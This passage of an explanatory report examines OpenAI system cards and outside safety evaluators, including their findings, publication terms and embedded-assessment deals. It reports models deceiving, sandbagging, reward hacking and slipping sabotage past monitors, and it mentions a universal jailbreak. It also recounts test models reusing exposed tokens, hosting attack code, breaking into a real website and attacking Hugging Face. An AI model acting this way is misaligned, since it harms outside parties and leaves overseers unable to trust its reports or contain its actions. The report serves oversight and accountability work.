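That conclusion no longer held for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, the model solved every challenge in Irregular's set of individual hacking skills and 7 of 11 in a newer set of longer operations, where GPT-5.4 had solved 5. A challenge counts as solved even if most attempts fail, and GPT-5.5's average success rate on the longer operations was 26%, up from 9% for GPT-5.4. The cost per success also fell by a factor of 2.7. Irregular now expected the model to significantly help novices and moderately skilled attackers with tasks such as exploiting software flaws, and to give some help even to highly skilled attackers. It still saw obstacles to real attacks, including the model's poor operational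 security (the precautions that keep an attacker from being noticed or traced).

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5 and found its biological abilities similar to o3's. On a test of practical virology knowledge, GPT-5 scored 41.4%, while human experts, who each answered only questions suited to their field, scored 22.6%. The normal version of GPT-5 refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer tasks, so SecureBio used the version without safety refusals to measure the model's abilities.

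### The US and UK institutes

The passages on the institutes in the o1 and o3 cards include no results from their tests. The GPT-5.5 card is far more informative. Both institutes had access to a version of the model close to the one OpenAI released and another that refused fewer hacking requests, which let them measure its ability to hack separately from its willingness to do so.

CAISI, the US institute, tested GPT-5.5's abilities in hacking and biology. The model outperformed earlier GPT models on hacking challenges and a test of finding software flaws, but CAISI's experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they tried it themselves.

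The UK AI Security Institute measured a larger gain. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% (±12.9 points) of expert-level hacking tasks when given five attempts at each, compared with 71.4% (±19.8) for GPT-5.4, though those ranges overlap. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten tries, which GPT-5.4 had never done. The institute estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours.

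The institute thought GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help once it had access to them. It cautioned that the simulation left out many of the defences found in real networks. But performance was still improving at the computing limits the institute had set, so the model could score higher with more computing power.

The institute also published its GPT-5.5 results separately from OpenAI's card, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported. It tested the safeguards too and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. Its role has since grown beyond testing for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has sections on the institute's tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it.

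### Who could read the chain of thought?

Apollo couldn't read o1's chain of thought, so it asked o1 for brief summaries of its reasoning, but a model that deceives in its answers might also deceive in its summaries. METR had a similar problem with o3. It saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in the model's outputs but noted that sandbagging wouldn't necessarily show up there. Detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

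OpenAI first gave METR and Apollo access to a model's reasoning for GPT-5. Apollo could see the reasoning at a limited rate, and METR could see it in some of its tests. METR used o4-mini to screen 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People who read some of the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes identified that it was in a test, and in one case it correctly named METR's task. OpenAI says both assessors have used such access since then, and METR could get the raw chain of thought for GPT-5.6 Sol through the API.

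Reading a model's chain of thought only helps if it reflects what the model is doing. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. It gave OpenAI credit for not training the model to make its chain of thought look better. But METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

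This argument makes it hard to treat any result as good news, because a model that appears to have improved may only have become better at avoiding detection. METR says that testing before release can't show which has happened, because that would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's next major model, Astra, controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write incriminating things in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without being caught and sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. The card also reports that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and that OpenAI has seen no hidden messages in its reasoning. Even so, the access that METR and Apollo gained with GPT-5 is probably less useful with Astra.

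### Do OpenAI's summaries match the assessors' reports?

OpenAI's summary of Apollo's work on GPT-5 agrees with Apollo's own account but puts the good news first. It opens with the 4% deception rate and compares it with o3's 8%. Further down, it reports that GPT-5 still deceives in some situations and that its reasoning about tests makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* opens with the finding that GPT-5 has deceptive tendencies, then adds that the rates are lower than o3's and gives examples.

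More significantly, OpenAI's summary in the o3 card leaves out the word "preliminary", which METR used to describe its evaluation of o3 and o4-mini. The summary does mention the 15 days of access, the reward hacking and METR's view that tests of a finished model can offer only limited assurance, so a careful reader could guess that the results were provisional.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 is more informative than Apollo Research's own web page, which lists only the overall conclusion that Apollo found no evidence of substantially higher risk. The card includes a less flattering result, the 29% rate of false claims about the impossible task.

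## How much do the cards disclose, and is the criticism fair?

OpenAI names its main outside assessors in the cards and summarises many of their findings, but until late 2025 it published little about the terms they worked under. Those terms let OpenAI block anything an assessor wants to publish about an unreleased model. Much of the criticism of the early cards is fair, though some is overstated, and OpenAI has since fixed some of the problems.

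### What can an assessor publish?

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts for testing models before release. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. They may use their work for research and academic publication if the use isn't commercial, they reveal nothing confidential without permission, and OpenAI first approves the text in writing.

"Confidential" covers the assessor's own work product, the terms of the contract, and all outputs of models that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date. Each saved version counts as a separate model, so an assessor who tested an early checkpoint of o3 still needs approval to publish the results after o3 is released. Another excerpt, apparently from a different kind of agreement, has looser terms. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers can publish non-commercial work on the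 public version of a model without approval.

An assessor who finds that a checkpoint deceives users can tell OpenAI and ask to publish the finding. If OpenAI refuses, the assessor can wait for the release, repeat the test on the public model and publish that result. OpenAI confirmed this route in its 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute. But repeating the test may be impossible if it needed the raw chain of thought or a version of the model without refusals, neither of which is available to the public.

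OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It approved Apollo's report on o1, which contains plenty of unflattering material, so it doesn't block all bad news. However, the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds, and outsiders can't count the findings it has refused to approve.

OpenAI has more control over the cards themselves. It told the Future of Life Institute that it has the "final say" on their content, although it shows assessors its summaries of their work before publishing.

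OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but assessors still need OpenAI to invite them back.

### Did OpenAI test the o1 it released?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that most of the card described a weaker model than the one OpenAI shipped. He had noticed that o1 often scored below its predecessor, o1-preview. In its hacking tests, for example, OpenAI reports that o1 solved 46% of high-school-level challenges, 13% of college-level ones and 13% of professional ones, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview.

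Mowshowitz quotes a social media post by an OpenAI employee who goes by Roon. Roon said OpenAI had run the Preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions than the released o1. He added that these tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off what it can do. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which parts of the card described the released model and had received no substantive reply two days later. He also couldn't tell whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a more powerful version.

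OpenAI disclosed part of this by writing in the card that the model in its Preparedness tests was "near-final" and that the released model's scores might differ. But readers would probably expect small differences in either direction, when at least one employee knew that the released model was better.

OpenAI uses these scores to argue that a model falls short of a dangerous level of ability, so testing a weaker version of the model makes the argument less reliable. OpenAI calls its Preparedness results a lower bound on a model's ability, and Mowshowitz replies that showing a model to be safe takes an upper bound. He thought it unlikely that o1 deserved a "high" rating, which would have barred its release. He was more worried that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to miss a "high" rating in a later model.

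Mowshowitz's title claims too much, though. Roon was talking about the Preparedness tests, and Mowshowitz extended the point to nearly everything else OpenAI had run. He also assumed that METR had the final o1 because METR's results were so much stronger than OpenAI's, but OpenAI says METR tested an earlier checkpoint. That weakens his contrast between METR's o1 and OpenAI's, but METR's result still suggests that even an unfinished o1 could do more than OpenAI's own tests had shown.

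By 2025 OpenAI had changed its practice somewhat. It told the Future of Life Institute that assessors of o3 received the final launch candidate as well as early checkpoints.

### Missing and late results

In the o1 card, OpenAI didn't explain why it left out the US and UK institutes' results or say where readers could find them. The o3 card at least lists the subjects the institutes covered. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outsiders' findings "where possible and relevant". Government tests for biological and hacking abilities seem relevant to a safety report, so either OpenAI couldn't report the results or it chose not to. The criticism is weaker for GPT-5.5, whose card includes both government institutes' results.

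OpenAI may have acted on results even when it left them out of a card. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says its work with the two institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems, but readers can't tell from the o1 card whether that was true of o1.

The problem with deep research was that Pro subscribers had the tool before the card came out. OpenAI says in the card that it finished "rigorous safety testing", its Preparedness tests and its governance reviews before that first launch, then did more human and automated testing before widening access.

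Releasing a product in stages is a reasonable way to limit risk, and it gave OpenAI time to improve its tests. But deep research was the first model OpenAI had rated "medium" for cybersecurity, and its first customers used it without a published account of its risks. OpenAI also gives no dates for the red teaming, so readers can't tell how much of it came before the first launch.

### Did testers get enough time?

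In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. OpenAI's disclosures since o1 don't show a steady decline in the time given to outside testers. METR, for example, had one week with GPT-4.5 but three weeks with GPT-5. These figures don't show whether outside testers had more time before o1, or how much time OpenAI gave its own staff.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its longest period of continuous outside access was more than two weeks. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported more than three weeks but wouldn't name its testers. xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. OpenAI let assessors send more queries than ordinary customers could, but capped the number.

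OpenAI was fairly open by the standards of the companies that answered. But two weeks may not be enough, given METR's doubts about how much of o1's ability it had drawn out.

Testing can also end too close to a release for OpenAI to act on what testers find. OpenAI says red teamers had access to versions of o1 until early December 2024, and it published the card on 5 December. OpenAI would have had little time to retrain the model, or even investigate properly, if they found a problem in the last few days.

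### What did the Transparency Index score?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025, rates AI developers on what they disclose. Its assessment of o3, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, awards one point or none on each indicator. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.) Two of the indicators concern outside testing:

- **Evaluation before release: 0.** A company must name its outside evaluators, give the terms of their work, including who controls publication, and disclose any payments. OpenAI had named METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the two government institutes, but the graders found nothing on terms or money.
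- **Parties contracted to evaluate risks: 1.** A company must disclose how many organisations and people of each kind it has contracted for this work. The graders accepted OpenAI's disclosure on the ground that it identified two contracted parties.

OpenAI submitted the same passage for both indicators. The zero is strict, because OpenAI had been fairly open about who did the testing, but the information it was marked down for was indeed missing. The point is generous, because the graders' supporting quotation names only the two government institutes and describes OpenAI giving them early access, not contracting them.

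OpenAI's November 2025 post supplied much of what the graders wanted. Readers still can't tell from it which assessors were paid for o3 or which contract each signed, because OpenAI describes the contract excerpts only as illustrative.

### The o1 comparison against OpenAI's own list

In May 2026 OpenAI recommended that reports on third-party evaluations disclose six things. The table applies them to the Red Teaming Network's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, in which testers rated o1 safer about 60% of the time.

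| Item | What the o1 card gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A comparison of o1's safety with GPT-4o's, combined with open-ended exploration | Little |
| Content | Testers chose their own topics; only conversations with an answer they considered unsafe counted | The topics, the prompts and the number of conversations excluded |
| Tested system | o1 and GPT-4o, with their names hidden | Which version of o1, its reasoning setting and any tools |
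| Budget | Red teamers had access from October to early December | The number of testers, conversations and turns, and the hours worked |
| Elicitation | Free-form conversations aimed at unsafe behaviour | The full instructions, and how often testers used jailbreaks |
| Validity checks | OpenAI looked for patterns in the conversations o1 lost | Second opinions on the ratings, a margin of error, and how far terse refusals affected the result |

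OpenAI also lists in the card the four options testers had for rating each conversation.

The published percentages do reveal something about the number of conversations. If OpenAI calculated them from simple counts, the smallest total that produces 59.75%, 28.48% and 11.76% is 323, made up of 193 wins for o1, 92 for GPT-4o and 38 ties. Larger totals, such as 646, also fit. With 323 independent conversations, the 95% margin of error on o1's share would be:

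1.96 × √(0.5975 × 0.4025 / 323) ≈ 0.053

That margin of error is about five percentage points, so o1's lead is too large to attribute to chance. But conversations by the same tester aren't independent, so the true margin of error could be much wider if a few testers wrote most of them. Not knowing the number of testers therefore matters more than not knowing the number of conversations.

It would be unfair to say OpenAI broke its own rules here, because the list came out almost 18 months after the o1 card and OpenAI wrote it for third-party evaluations, mainly of models that carry out long tasks with tools. The list also allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. Still, disclosing the number of testers would not have helped an attacker. OpenAI did better in later cards, adding second raters and margins of error for o3-mini and giving the number and backgrounds of the attack-planning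 testers for GPT-5.

### When outside tests reached real systems

Giving assessors deeper access and weaker safeguards also carries risks. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described two sets of hacking tests in which such access had gone wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking safeguards and gave it live internet access so that it could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute told the model which simulated networks to attack, but not how it could use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's model had left exposed, registered accounts with outside services and put a server containing attack code on the public internet. OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server. The institute found 19 such events, and the other 17 involved another company's models.

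Irregular's tests affected a real website. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test environment, and the name it had invented for a fictional target happened to match a real domain. An OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently through a basic flaw, then found and used login details there.

OpenAI responded by promising to review how it handles outside tests. The review would cover:

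- how OpenAI identifies the riskier tests and agrees their scope;
- requests for internet access or lowered safeguards;
- isolation, monitoring, the handling of login details, and when to stop a test;
- how quickly testers report incidents.

The last point matters because the UK institute noticed the activity on 28 July but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. OpenAI published its account the next day, far faster than it has disclosed some test results. But these were plans for a review, not finished safeguards. Stricter limits could also make the tests less informative, since the institute had allowed internet access to make them realistic. OpenAI says it wants to preserve the value of rigorous testing.

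### Embedded assessors

A separate incident led to larger changes. OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After details emerged, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access on the grounds that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

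The negotiations were mostly about publication. OpenAI had said that assessors should have "editorial independence", but it and Anthropic sought significant control over what assessors could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that assessors would take trade secrets to competitors. That fear is reasonable, but another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. OpenAI had already said in a September document that developers should have time to fix problems before publication and the right to request redactions, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

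On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The terms vary by assessor.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually specific about the terms of the assessment. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce controls its report and can tell readers which requests for access OpenAI turned down and whether redactions affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets an unredacted version. Transluce can't publish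 results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a larger Apollo project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the project's publication terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can tell its readers so.

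The 2025 contracts were confidential and let OpenAI withhold approval. These terms are better in one important way, because Apollo and Transluce can now explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their work, which makes it riskier for OpenAI to hide a bad result. Transluce's agreement keeps the restriction on unreleased models, though, and the most serious risks may appear in those models first.

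This is not employee-like access, and Transluce explicitly rejects the comparison. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

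Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's voluntary programme but concluded that it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He is right on both points. METR's agreement is closer to an independent assessment, because METR can set its own priorities, within the access agreed with OpenAI, when it looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.
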